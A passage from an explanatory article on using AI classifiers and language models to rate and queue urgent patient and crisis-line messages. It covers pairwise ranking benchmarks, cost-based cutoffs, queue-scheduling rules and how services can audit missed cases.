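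A trained classifier replaces the all-or-nothing match with weights. A simple one counts the words or phrases in a message, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. In the Sahar chats, phrases about a specific plan counted most strongly toward imminent risk, while phrases about depression counted against it. A person writing a list by hand would probably have treated both as warning signs. The classifier found only 49% of the imminent chats, and 47% of those it flagged were imminent. When Swaminathan and colleagues ran a classifier on the messages their phrase list had flagged, the share of flags that were real crises rose from 6% to 66%.

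Language models can assign an urgency level without training on local data. The developer describes the levels in a prompt, adds the message and has the model choose a level. The prompt can also include rules for hard cases. For example, human labelers for *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) went by the most severe symptom in a message, chose the higher of two levels when in doubt, and marked messages with too little information.

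Local guidelines and examples can make a model's urgency ratings agree more often with those of experts. Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 236 emergency patients in Hong Kong, using a five-level scale. The model's ratings matched the consensus of senior nurses for 54% of patients with a prompt alone, and for 80% when software added relevant guidelines and similar past cases to the prompt. Most of the improvement came from less overtriage.

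The Medicaid texts were much harder to classify. When instructed to err on the side of escalation, GPT-5.5 found 32% of the hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 found 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2%. Newer models have since replaced all three. A simple word-based classifier found 97%, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless messages. No method reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. The physicians mostly agreed with one another, so they evidently saw something in the texts that the software missed. GPT-5.5 and Claude missed more hazards when the prompt included eight labeled examples, although the examples might have been expected to help.

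Training a model on many examples may work better than showing it a few. On the Lebanese calls, a large Arabic language model identified none of the high-risk calls in the test set before training and two-thirds of them afterward. The test set had only 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk.

### PMR-Bench and comparing pairs

Gatto and colleagues argue that categories work poorly for an inbox, because clinicians disagree about what "urgent" means and categories don't rank the messages within them. They built PMR-Bench (for "patient message ranking"), in which a model reads two messages and picks the more urgent one. Its 1,569 messages include 1,121 from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions, and 388 from patients of a US hospital. Experts wrote the other 60 to resemble hospital messages and attached real, anonymized health records.

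For the forum and hospital messages, a language model read the clinician's reply and placed it on a six-level scale.

| Level | What the patient needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency care for life-threatening symptoms |
| 2 | Care the same day |
| 3 | A visit within one to three days |
| 4 | A visit, with no hurry |
| 5 | Home treatment with advice from a clinician |
| 6 | No medical attention |

The team then formed test pairs from messages at different levels and kept a pair only if a language model that saw both replies confirmed, under two prompts, which patient was more urgent. For the 60 written messages, nurses and physicians compared the pairs directly. The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it makes the test easier than a real inbox, where unclear cases must be ranked too.

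The team trained two kinds of model. UrgentSFT (for "supervised fine-tuning", or further training on labeled examples) answers yes or no to whether a new message is more urgent than an existing one. Because the order of the two messages can sway the answer, the software puts the question twice with the roles swapped. Let p(A, B) be the probability of "yes" when A is the new message and B the existing one. The comparison score is

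d(A, B) = p(A, B) − p(B, A),

and A goes first if d is positive. If the model leans toward "yes" for any new message, the lean raises both terms equally and cancels out. A lean that varies with the content of the messages would not cancel.

Suppose three patients write to a clinic. Patient A has chest tightness and a heavy left arm, patient B has a fever and a very sore throat, and patient C has had an aching knee for a month. The probabilities in this example are invented.

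| Pair | "Yes" with the first as new | "Yes" with the second as new | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the software had checked B and C only once, with C as the new message, the answer would have been "yes" and the knee message would have ranked above the fever message. Comparing the two messages in both directions corrects this. To sort the inbox, the software gives a message 1 + d points for each win. A gets 1.55 + 1.83 = 3.38, B gets 1.30 and C gets 0. The win rate mostly decides the order, and the margins break ties. An inbox of 30 messages needs 435 comparisons, or 870 answers, but a new arrival needs only 30 more comparisons because the software can reuse the old ones.

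The second model, UrgentReward, produces a score instead of a yes or no. Its prompt shows one message and calls for a more urgent one, and the model scores other patients' messages as possible responses. In training, it sees one response that really is more urgent and one that is less urgent, with scores r₁ and r₂. The Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))].

The expression in brackets is the probability the model gives to the correct order. If r₁ is 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If r₁ is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the total loss, so it corrects confident mistakes most strongly. To compare two messages, the software again scores them in both orders.

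Gatto and colleagues call a pair easy if its messages are at least four levels apart, medium if they are two or three apart, and hard if they are closer. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ordered correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

| Messages | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | MedGemma, no further training | 89% | 74% | 70% |
| Forum | UrgentSFT (MedGemma) | 98% | 85% | 87% |
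| Forum | UrgentReward (8B) | 93% | 82% | 85% |
| Hospital | MedGemma, no further training | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Hospital | UrgentSFT (MedGemma) | 92% | 78% | 72% |
| Hospital | UrgentReward (8B) | 92% | 81% | 63% |
| Expert-written | MedGemma, no further training | 95% | 73% | 63% |
| Expert-written | UrgentSFT (MedGemma) | 93% | 77% | 60% |
| Expert-written | UrgentReward (8B) | 91% | 73% | 62% |

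Across all difficulty levels, training raised the accuracy of MedGemma, Google's medical language model, from 76% to 88% on the forum and from 68% to 77% on hospital messages. On the pairs that clinicians compared directly, accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%. The training set for those pairs came from just 30 messages, which may explain the small gain. But the models may also have learned some quirks of how software turned replies into labels.

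### Choosing between categories and pairs

When Gatto and colleagues sorted whole inboxes, the best model trained to compare pairs of messages beat the best model trained to assign urgency levels on all three sources. Without such training, comparing pairs had no consistent advantage. GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, sorted the hospital inbox better by comparing pairs, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did better by assigning levels. These results are suggestive at best, because each source had only one inbox of about 30 messages.

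Patients with similar urgency are hard to rank in emergency departments too. Narang and colleagues adapted their method from *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* and tested it on 228,104 children's visits. GPT-5-mini picked the child with the more urgent ESI level in 73% of pairs. It was right for 96% of pairs with levels 1 and 5, but only 65% of pairs with levels 3 and 4, which made up half of all pairs.

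Pairwise answers can also contradict one another. Suppose the model in the worked example had judged C more urgent than A by 0.1. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no order fits all three answers, and only the margins put A first. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a coefficient, ζ = 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ, where T is the number of such circles and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. It equals 1 when there are no circles, and a service can calculate it without knowing the right answers. The paper tests three small open models on emergency patients and on people waiting for housing. Llama produced the fewest circles on every dataset, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the process was repeated with a fresh sample of pairs. A service should check both for circles and for changes between samples, though a model that passes both checks can still be consistently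 wrong.

A more basic limitation is that pairwise comparisons show only relative urgency. Someone ranks first even when all 30 patients are fine, and on a bad day the person ranked last may need an ambulance. A service can use comparisons to order its inbox, but to decide whom to escalate, it needs a category or a probability. It can also add a few reference messages of known urgency to the comparisons and see which patients rank above them.

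### What the system may look at

A system that reads only the current message intrudes least, but it may miss what makes the message urgent. A fever that would be minor in most adults is dangerous in a transplant recipient, who may not think to mention the transplant. The health record can supply that fact. On the expert-written messages, adding the record raised the trained MedGemma's accuracy from 70% to 73%, left UrgentReward's unchanged and lowered GPT-OSS's from 62% to 59%. The clinicians who labeled these pairs said they often used the record to break ties. Records also have gaps, and a model may treat a short list of diagnoses as a sign of good health when the patient can't afford to see a doctor.

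Earlier contacts can show that symptoms are getting worse, or that a doctor examined the same problem yesterday. On a crisis line, they may reveal a past suicide attempt, which Levi-Belz and colleagues describe as a sign of markedly higher near-term risk when the person also has a plan. But records of these contacts can also include staff judgments. If a counselor once described someone as a nuisance caller, the system may rank that person lower when they are in danger. One compromise is to give the system facts, such as a previous attempt, but withhold earlier ratings and staff comments.

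The inputs must be available when the system makes its rating. Narang and colleagues used notes that clinicians wrote after triage, although they kept only the sections closest to what a triage nurse would know. Wong's system used only what the nurse had recorded at triage, so its results better indicate how well a system would perform at triage.

### Asking before rating

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, notes that people often leave out details because they don't know which ones matter. Asking a short question can help more than using a better model. Suppose one in ten people who text only "hi" is urgent, and the system asks each of them whether they are in danger right now. If 80% of the urgent people and 5% of the others would say yes, a "yes" raises the probability of urgency from 10% to 64%, and a "no" lowers it to about 2%.

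Models don't reliably ask such questions on their own. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chatbots on simulated users. Three GPT-6 models scored 9 to 12 points higher with a receptive, informed patient than with one who left out more of the history. In one case, the model did exactly what the patient had requested and never obtained the missing history. *PersonaChatBench* suggests briefly explaining why a question matters, then asking a few targeted ones. The benefit can be measured with the method in *ELICITED* (2026), where different models question a patient and one fixed model rates the patient's ESI level from the answers, so any change in the rating comes from the questioning.

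Developers can also take the questions from an existing protocol. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues built a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It moves to the next step only when an answer is clear, and otherwise asks again. It handled 99% of 37,200 simulated answers acceptably, but it chose the right flowchart from the patient's opening statement only 85% of the time. Real patients may be less cooperative than simulated ones.

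Questions take time, and someone who has taken an overdose may stop replying. The system should therefore rate the first message at once, put the person in the queue, and update the rating as answers arrive. It can ask questions only when it has marked a message as too vague to rate or when an answer could change the person's place in the queue. If no answer comes, the rating should not fall, because the person may have lost consciousness.

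## Turning urgency scores into an order of service

An urgency score has no effect until the service uses it to decide what to do. For a yes-or-no action, such as a flag or a phone call, the service needs a cutoff. To decide who gets the next free counselor, it needs a rule that weighs each person's score against how long they have waited.

### Choosing a cutoff

Suppose a clinic has a nurse phone every patient whose message the system flags. If a message has probability p of being urgent, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a needless call. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of missing an emergency. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

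p > F / (F + M).

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this kind of rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

If the clinic considers a missed emergency 39 times as bad as a needless call, the cutoff is 1/40, or 2.5%. For 100 messages that each have a 4% chance of being urgent, flagging them all leads to about 96 needless calls, while flagging none misses about 4 emergencies. The clinic considers those 4 misses as bad as 156 needless calls, so it should flag the messages. If each message had a 1% chance, flagging them all would lead to about 99 needless calls and prevent about one missed emergency, which the clinic considers as bad as 39 needless calls, so it should leave them unflagged.

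The ratio of 39 to 1 is a value judgment, and the service should make it rather than the developer. Clinicians know what a missed emergency does to a patient, and managers know what else the nurse could be doing. Patients suffer from both errors, so they should have a say too. To set the ratio, the service can ask all three groups how many needless calls they would accept to catch one emergency. A 50% cutoff, a common default, treats a needless call as just as bad as a missed emergency. The cutoff should also depend on the action: an unwanted police visit can do lasting harm, so sending police should require a much higher cutoff than making a phone call.

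The rule works only if the probabilities are roughly right. Some services now get them from decision models. As *GLiDE* (2026) explains, these models take a case, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. *TrialJev* (2026) tested one of them, TypeSafe's Jev, on whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. With a cutoff of 0.5, its accuracy was 64%. A correction fitted on separate data moved the effective cutoff to about 0.115 and raised accuracy to 81%. If Jev's probabilities had been well calibrated, the best cutoff would have been about 0.5, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

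The wording of the question also matters, because a cutoff chosen for one wording may be badly wrong for another. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), decision models read 300 triage notes and judged whether each patient needed immediate care. Several counted ESI 2 and 3 patients as immediate. When the question defined immediate care as level 1 rather than levels 2 to 5, the five larger models stopped doing so, and their accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points.

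### The cμ rule

To order a queue, the service has to compare people instead of judging each one alone. The classic method is the cμ ("c-mu") rule, which gives priority to the group with the largest value of c times μ (Chen and Dong, 2021, *Scheduling with Service-Time Information*). Here c is the harm from each further minute that a person in the group waits, and μ is the service rate, the number of people in that group the counselor could help per minute.

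For example, two people are waiting. The first may be in danger. Each minute of delay causes 50 units of harm and the conversation will take 10 minutes, so μ is 0.1 and cμ is 5. The second needs a shelter's phone number. Each minute of delay causes 4 units of harm and the answer takes 30 seconds, so μ is 2 and cμ is 8. The rule puts the shelter question first. That delays the first person by 30 seconds, causing 25 units of harm, whereas the opposite order would delay the second person by 10 minutes, causing 40.

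A crisis line might reasonably leave μ out. Including it favors people who can be helped quickly, so someone whose distress will take an hour to talk through could drop down the queue for that reason alone. Leaving it out allows somewhat more total harm but keeps the ranking based on need. In the text line from earlier, urgent conversations take no longer than others, so μ doesn't change the order.

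The basic rule assumes that every minute of a person's wait has the same cost. If later minutes cost more, the service can use the generalized cμ rule, which replaces c with the cost of the next minute given how long the person has already waited. For example, if the total cost rises with the square of the wait, the cost of the next minute rises in proportion to the wait. A person with a cost weight of 1 who has waited an hour then ranks level with a person with a weight of 20 who has waited three minutes. A person with a low weight therefore gets a turn eventually, whereas the basic rule keeps putting them behind every newcomer with a higher c.

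### Allowing for wrong flags

Both versions require the service to know who is urgent. A natural shortcut is to treat every flagged person as urgent and every unflagged person as not urgent. Lee and colleagues call this the naive rule and show that it gives the wrong order, because the cost of a delay depends on a person's true condition. Their alternative, the Pcμ rule, gives each predicted group the average cost of the people who are really in it:

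cost of a group = Σ (share of the group that truly belongs to class k) × (cost of delay for class k).

The shares come from the classifier's error table, which records how often it puts each true class into each predicted one.

The text line's imperfect triage system flags 17 people in every 100. Eight of them are urgent, so 53% of the flags are wrong. Of the 83 people it leaves unflagged, two are urgent, or 2.4%. Suppose a minute's delay costs an urgent person 50 units and anyone else 1 unit. The average costs are then

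flagged: (8 × 50 + 9 × 1) / 17 = 24.1

unflagged: (2 × 50 + 81 × 1) / 83 = 2.2.

An urgent person's cost is 50 times a non-urgent person's, but a flagged person's expected cost is only about 11 times an unflagged person's. Wrong flags halve the average cost among flagged people, and the two urgent people who were missed more than double the average among unflagged people.

If each minute of waiting does the same harm, the correction doesn't change the order here, because flagged people still come first. It matters when each extra minute does more harm than the last. If harm grows with the square of the wait, an unflagged person should overtake a flagged one after waiting about 11 times as long, or about 55 minutes if the flagged person has waited 5. The naive rule would make the unflagged person wait more than four hours.

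Squared costs are a problem for a crisis line, however, because they treat the first moments of waiting as costing almost nothing. Lee and colleagues assume this for every class. A person who has just written about an overdose would therefore start behind everyone else in the queue. If someone unflagged had already waited 100 minutes when the newcomer wrote, the newcomer would need 10 minutes to overtake them. A service can fix this by adding a starting cost, for instance by calculating everyone's place as if they had waited 10 minutes longer than they have. The flagged newcomer would then start ahead of anyone unflagged who had waited less than about 100 minutes.

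Lee and colleagues prove that no other rule does better in the long run, under fairly strict conditions. A single worker must be operating close to full capacity, and the scheduler must know the arrival rates, the service times, the error table and how much harm waiting does. Each further minute of waiting must do more harm than the last. Nobody can leave before being served, and in the main version of the model, the worker can pause one job to start another. Crisis lines meet few of these conditions exactly. Lee and colleagues warn that the error table may be biased if it comes mostly from cases that staff reviewed, and on a crisis line it will also omit people who left before anyone answered.

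Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of content moderation, where reviewers check online comments and harmful ones do more damage the longer they stay up. The comments came from real news discussions, and at least ten people had labeled each one. The researchers sorted them into ten classes by whether a comment was toxic and which of five groups it mentioned. The simulation penalized delay 10 to 25 times as heavily for toxic comments as for harmless ones, and a language model predicted which were toxic. Over 50,000 simulated runs, the Pcμ rule came about 30% closer than the naive rule to the delay penalty of a scheduler that knew every true class. It also beat the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

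The advantage persisted when arrival and review rates differed from those the rule expected. But the researchers chose the costs themselves and used them both to set the order and to score the result. A help line that misjudges its costs may gain less.

### When the more accurate system is worse

Accuracy, the share of all ratings that are correct, poorly predicts how well a system will order a queue. On the text line, a system that flags nobody is 90% accurate because nine in ten people aren't urgent. The imperfect triage system is 89% accurate, yet it cuts the average urgent wait from 90 minutes to 30. The table applies the earlier waiting-time formulas to two more systems.

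| System | Accuracy | Mean wait, urgent | Mean wait, not urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 90% | 90 min | 90 min |
| 50% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 93% | 53 min | 94 min |
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 89% | 30 min | 97 min |
| 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 82% | 17 min | 98 min |

The least accurate system gives urgent people the shortest wait, because its extra mistakes are false flags, which delay urgent people much less than misses do. Similarly, when Chen and Dong gave priority to short jobs, they found that wrongly sending a short job to the slow queue did more damage than letting a long one into the fast queue.

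There is a limit to this, because a system that flags everyone restores the order of arrival. The point at which extra flags stop helping depends on how busy the service is. Let C be the average cost per minute of delay across everyone who writes in, and G the part of that average that comes from flagged people. With load ρ and a share φ of people flagged, the waiting-time formulas imply that flagging one more kind of person reduces total harm if their expected cost per minute is above

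(C − ρG) / (1 − ρφ).

With the 50-to-1 costs, C is 5.9 and G is 4.09 for the system with 80% sensitivity. At 90% load, the expression comes to 2.6, so it is worth flagging people whose probability of urgency is as low as 3%. At 50% load, that threshold is about 7%. A service can therefore lower its cutoff on busy nights without changing the scores.

Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch in their simulation. They retrained the last layer of their toxicity classifier 500 times, weighting its errors differently each time. Among models with 80–85% accuracy, the predicted queue cost varied by up to 15–20%, and some less accurate models had lower costs. But choosing a model by predicted queue cost instead of weighted accuracy reduced that cost by only 2–3%. For a service that already has a system, moving the cutoff is much easier than retraining and may achieve more.

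### Protecting people with low ratings

Any priority rule can leave some people waiting for a very long time. Chen and Dong simulated a queue at 95% load with two priority classes. The average time from arrival to the end of service fell from 20 times the length of a typical job to about 8 for all users combined. For the low-priority class, it rose from 23 to 89, which is nearly 15 hours if a typical conversation lasts ten minutes.

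A maximum wait is the simplest protection. The 988 line does something similar by sending unanswered texts to a national backup pool after five minutes. The limit should depend on when waiting becomes dangerous for someone with a low rating. Moving people who reach the limit to the front would put them ahead of someone who has just taken an overdose, so it is safer to have a counselor read their messages at once, or to rank them with the flagged people in order of arrival. If too many people reach the limit, it stops working because most of the queue has priority. When that starts to happen, the service is short of staff, and changing the ranking won't fix that.

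Reserved capacity can protect flagged or unflagged people. A line could give every fifth conversation to the unflagged person who has waited longest. This would rarely change anything on an ordinary night, when only 17% of people are flagged, but it would ensure that unflagged people still get served during a surge of flags. A line could also keep a counselor free for urgent people. On the text line, flagged people wait 10.6 minutes on average, and 9 of those minutes are spent waiting for the current conversation to end. A free counselor can shorten those 9 minutes, which better ranking can't do, but everyone else waits longer while that counselor sits idle.

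Reassessment can find urgent people the service missed at first. Software can ask everyone still waiting after 15 minutes whether anything has changed or whether they are in danger. If 80% of urgent people and 5% of others answered yes, as assumed in the earlier example of a person who texts only "hi", then 1.6 of the 2 urgent people among the 83 unflagged would move up the queue, along with about 4 of the 81 others. Most of the missed urgent people would then wait less than half an hour instead of 106 minutes. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who hid their danger in their first message may hide it again.

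A system can also keep revising its rating as information arrives. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows a conversation between a clinician and a patient and repeatedly decides whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. If an apparent head injury turns out to be a stroke, a system that rated the patient only at the start will miss the change.

### Cases the system can't settle

When a message is ambiguous, the service can put it in a separate class for a person to check. Including "not sure" among a model's options is an unreliable way to find such messages. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Jev chose between urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care and asking for more information. Asking was the right choice in 37 of 135 test situations, and Jev chose it in 3. The best of the four general language models in the study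 chose it in 10. When You and colleagues instead asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it identified 36 of the 37, but it also flagged 54 of the other 98 as needing more information.

A stricter cutoff helped only partly. You et al. chose one that kept needless requests to 10% in their tuning data. On the test cases, the rate was about 15%, and Jev caught 26 of the 37. A service that copies a cutoff from a developer's data should therefore expect more work than the developer's figures suggest.

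Decision models also often fail to abstain when classifying customer-service requests. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) tested nine of them on requests that fit none of the listed categories. Most of the nine correctly chose "no answer" for only 6–27% of these requests, while the general-purpose Gemini-3.8-Flash did so for 85%.

The usual alternative is to let the system settle the cases where its confidence is high, a share called its coverage, and pass the rest on. On medical exam questions, a confidence cutoff of 0.90 let Jev settle 69% with an error rate of 1.7%, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tested the approach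 on diagnoses, scoring each by how well the evidence supported it. When the system automatically accepted the best-supported half, 98.9% of those diagnoses were correct, and the half that went to clinicians contained 96.6% of all misdiagnoses.

The same study shows why a language model's stated confidence can be a poor basis for a cutoff. The model gave more than 60% of cases a probability of either 1.0 or 0.95, so the cutoff fell inside a large group of ties. For a target of 98% correct, the system could accept from 40% to 60% of cases, depending on how the software broke the ties.

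A low error rate among settled cases can mislead a triage service. Only 2.4% of the people the text line leaves unflagged are urgent, but they make up a fifth of all urgent people. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a better measure, the share of the system's errors that reach reviewers, given the number of cases they have time to check. A triage service should count missed urgent people separately from false flags.

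Sending every uncertain answer to a human can quickly use up reviewers' time. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) did this for answers with a confidence below 0.95, and the human had to check 40% of them all. Each report raised 25 questions, and even with a cutoff of 0.8, at least 89% of reports had one or more answers that needed checking. A triage system that asks several questions about each person could likewise send nearly everyone to a reviewer. As with questions to the user, it should defer to a reviewer only when the reviewer's answer could change the person's place in the queue.

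People in the uncertain class also need a place in the queue while they wait for the check. Putting them last would be risky, because many of them may be urgent. A service can place them by expected cost. On the text line, a person with a 20% chance of being urgent has an expected cost of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8, about five times that of an unflagged person and a little under half that of a flagged one, so they belong in a class between the two. The service can later review who was in the uncertain class. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) does this for breast scans, using pathology results to see which kinds of case ended up in the review queue.

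Adding many more classes would probably bring smaller gains. When Chen and Dong ranked jobs by predicted length at 95% load, two classes cut the average queue from 21 jobs to 11, and a complete ranking cut it only to 8.5. Three classes are also easier for staff to follow and to explain to users who ask why they are still waiting.

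## Checking whether the ratings are accurate

Setting a cutoff or queue rule requires an estimate of how often the system is wrong. The developer's figures may not hold for a service's own users, so the service has to measure the errors itself. It also needs to compare them with the errors in human triage. Human triage is far from perfect, so a system that misses one urgent person in seven could still be an improvement.

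### How often triage nurses are wrong

The best estimate comes from the 5.3 million emergency visits that Sax and colleagues studied. Five emergency physicians and three nurses listed treatments that show how sick a patient was. The list of the most serious treatments has life-saving steps taken within an hour of arrival, such as ventilation, transfusion or transfer to intensive care. A second list has the same steps taken later in the visit, plus certain critical medicines. Treatments on either list are called critical interventions below. Software then compared each patient's treatment with the level the nurse had assigned.

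| Nurse's rating | Too low if the patient had | Too high if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical intervention |
| 2 | A life-saving step within an hour | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | Any critical intervention | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | Two or more kinds of resource, a hospital admission, or any listed treatment | No resources |
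| 5 | Any resource, a hospital admission, or any listed treatment | (not possible) |

The team adjusted these definitions using more than 400 records. Pairs of clinicians then reviewed another 200 without seeing the software's results and agreed with them on 96%. The disagreements mostly involved pain, long consultations and social problems, which records capture poorly.

By these definitions, nurses gave the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, rating 3.3% of patients too low and 28.9% too high. They gave a rating of 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention (their sensitivity), and their specificity was 83.4%. Together with the number of patients at each level, these figures imply that about 3% of all patients needed a critical intervention, and that only about one in nine of those rated 1 or 2 did, a positive predictive value of about 11%. Rating the other eight as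 urgent was not necessarily a mistake, because a nurse has to treat a possible heart attack as urgent before anyone knows whether it is one. An AI system with a positive predictive value of 11% would be no worse than the nurses in this respect.

Many of the errors were small. Sax and colleagues classed a third of the undertriage as meaningful, mostly patients at level 3 or 4 who needed a critical intervention. They classed a quarter of the overtriage as meaningful because a patient at level 2 or 3 used no resources. Some of the serious errors followed a pattern. Among level 3 patients whom the software counted as undertriaged because they got a critical medicine, about half got concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar. More than half of those patients were taking insulin or another diabetes drug that can cause low blood sugar. A triage nurse could catch many of these cases if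 the record system flagged the drug.

The definitions rely on hindsight, so a patient who is stable at triage and collapses two hours later counts as undertriaged. The handbook puts the health worker with the needle injury at level 2, but the software counts that rating as too high if the visit involves one blood test and some pills. The study also left out people who went home before a clinician saw them, and it didn't follow patients' outcomes, so it can't show how much harm the errors did. All the hospitals used version 4 of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals, and errors also differed by race, so a service should measure its own staff's errors instead of relying on these averages.

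### Setting up an audit

An audit starts with a written definition of an urgent contact. The service should settle it before anyone looks at the system's ratings, so that nobody can change the definition afterward to excuse a missed case. Two clinicians should review each case without seeing the system's rating, and the service should record how often they disagree. The choice of definition can greatly affect the results. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage rates from 8% to 29%. The study with the lowest undertriage rate counted only errors that could cause harm, which may account for part of the gap.

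Test cases should come from the service's own users, in the form the system first received them. Researchers often test models on vignettes, short written cases with a known answer, and choose the mix of cases themselves. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six language models on 50 vignettes, half of them emergencies. The models recognized emergencies well but often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. A model that is right about 98% of emergencies and 80% of other cases would score 89% on an even mix, but only about 80% at a clinic where 2% of contacts are emergencies.

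The service should then count missed people and false alarms at the cutoff it uses. Managers can act on these counts more easily when they are given per 10,000 contacts rather than as percentages. To compare the system fairly with nurses, the service can set the cutoff so that both flag the same share of people, then compare how many urgent people each finds. Otherwise the system can look better just because it flags more people.

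Calibration needs a separate check, in which the service groups contacts by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who turned out to be urgent. If only 5% of the people scored at about 20% are urgent, the system overstates their risk fourfold. It may still put people in the right order, but any cutoff or queue rule that relies on the probabilities will give these people too much priority.

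### Finding the people the system missed

False alarms are easy to count because staff respond to every flag, but misses are much harder to find. Suppose a service gets 10,000 contacts, 2% of them urgent, and its system has 86% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags 172 of the 200 urgent contacts, misses 28, and raises 980 false alarms. The 28 misses are among 8,848 unflagged contacts, or about one in 316.

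If reviewers read 500 unflagged contacts at random, they will find 1.6 of the missed people on average, with about a one in five chance of finding none. If they found two, they would estimate 35 misses overall and a sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 98%. Even if they found none, sensitivity could be as low as 76%. To find ten missed people, they would have to read about 3,200 contacts.

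Most missed people probably have scores just below the system's cutoff, so reviewers can search more efficiently by reading more contacts there and fewer at the bottom. The numbers in this table are invented, but they add up to the same 28 misses.

| Score | Unflagged contacts | Missed people | Contacts reviewed | Misses expected in the sample | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
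| Just below the cutoff | 1,000 | 22 | 250 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Middle | 2,848 | 5 | 150 | 0.3 | 19 |
| Lowest | 5,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 50 |

With the same 500 reviews, the service can now expect to find almost six missed people instead of fewer than two. Because reviewers read a quarter of the top group but only one in 50 of the bottom group, each missed person they find must count as four in the top group and 50 in the bottom group. If they find six people just below the cutoff and nobody lower down, the estimate is 6 × 4 = 24 misses, and sensitivity is 172/196, or 88%. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used weights of this kind in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, when two people checked a sample of 240 chatbot recommendations.

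The estimate is still rough. In this example, sampling by score cuts the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 22 to 14. A random sample would need more than 1,000 contacts to do as well. If the system and its users stay much the same, the service can combine six monthly audits and bring the standard error of the monthly average down to about 6. After a major model update, the service should start a new average.

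Reviewers should include the lowest scores in the audit. A system that doesn't recognize a kind of emergency will give it a low score, and an audit that looks only near the cutoff will never find it. A single miss in the bottom group would raise the estimated number of misses by 50, which is a good reason to read more contacts there the following month. The service can also review everyone who wrote again within a day, complained or later needed an ambulance as a separate group. These people are more likely to have had urgent cases, and each miss counts only once because reviewers read every case in the group.

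### What an AUC leaves out

Many studies of AI triage summarize accuracy with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who isn't urgent. A system that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every urgent person above everyone who isn't urgent has an AUC of 1.

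Ashour and El-Banna (2026) combined four studies of AI triage models that predict critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The pooled AUC was 0.874. The studies differed widely, and the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be from 0.803 to 0.922. In four studies in the review that compared an AI model with another method, the AI model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. These results are good evidence that the models can separate sicker patients from less sick ones.

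The AUC averages over all cutoffs, but a service has to act at a particular one. Suppose three systems each have an AUC of 0.874 and scores that follow bell curves. They differ only in how widely the scores of urgent people are spread compared with everyone else's.

| Spread of urgent people's scores | Sensitivity at 90% specificity | Sensitivity at 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 50% | 93% |
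| Equally wide | 63% | 86% |
| Twice as wide | 74% | 85% |

At 90% specificity, the third system finds 148 of 200 urgent people and the first finds only 100, with the same number of false alarms. If the service can tolerate flagging 30% of the people who aren't urgent, the first system is the best of the three. The AUC also doesn't measure calibration. If a developer halves every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but all the predicted risks are now wrong.

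Ashour and El-Banna reach the same conclusion, and they found that studies often reported too little about calibration or performance at particular cutoffs. They project that AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. Most hospitals would find that tradeoff attractive, but the projection depends on assumed cutoffs and base rates.

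### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

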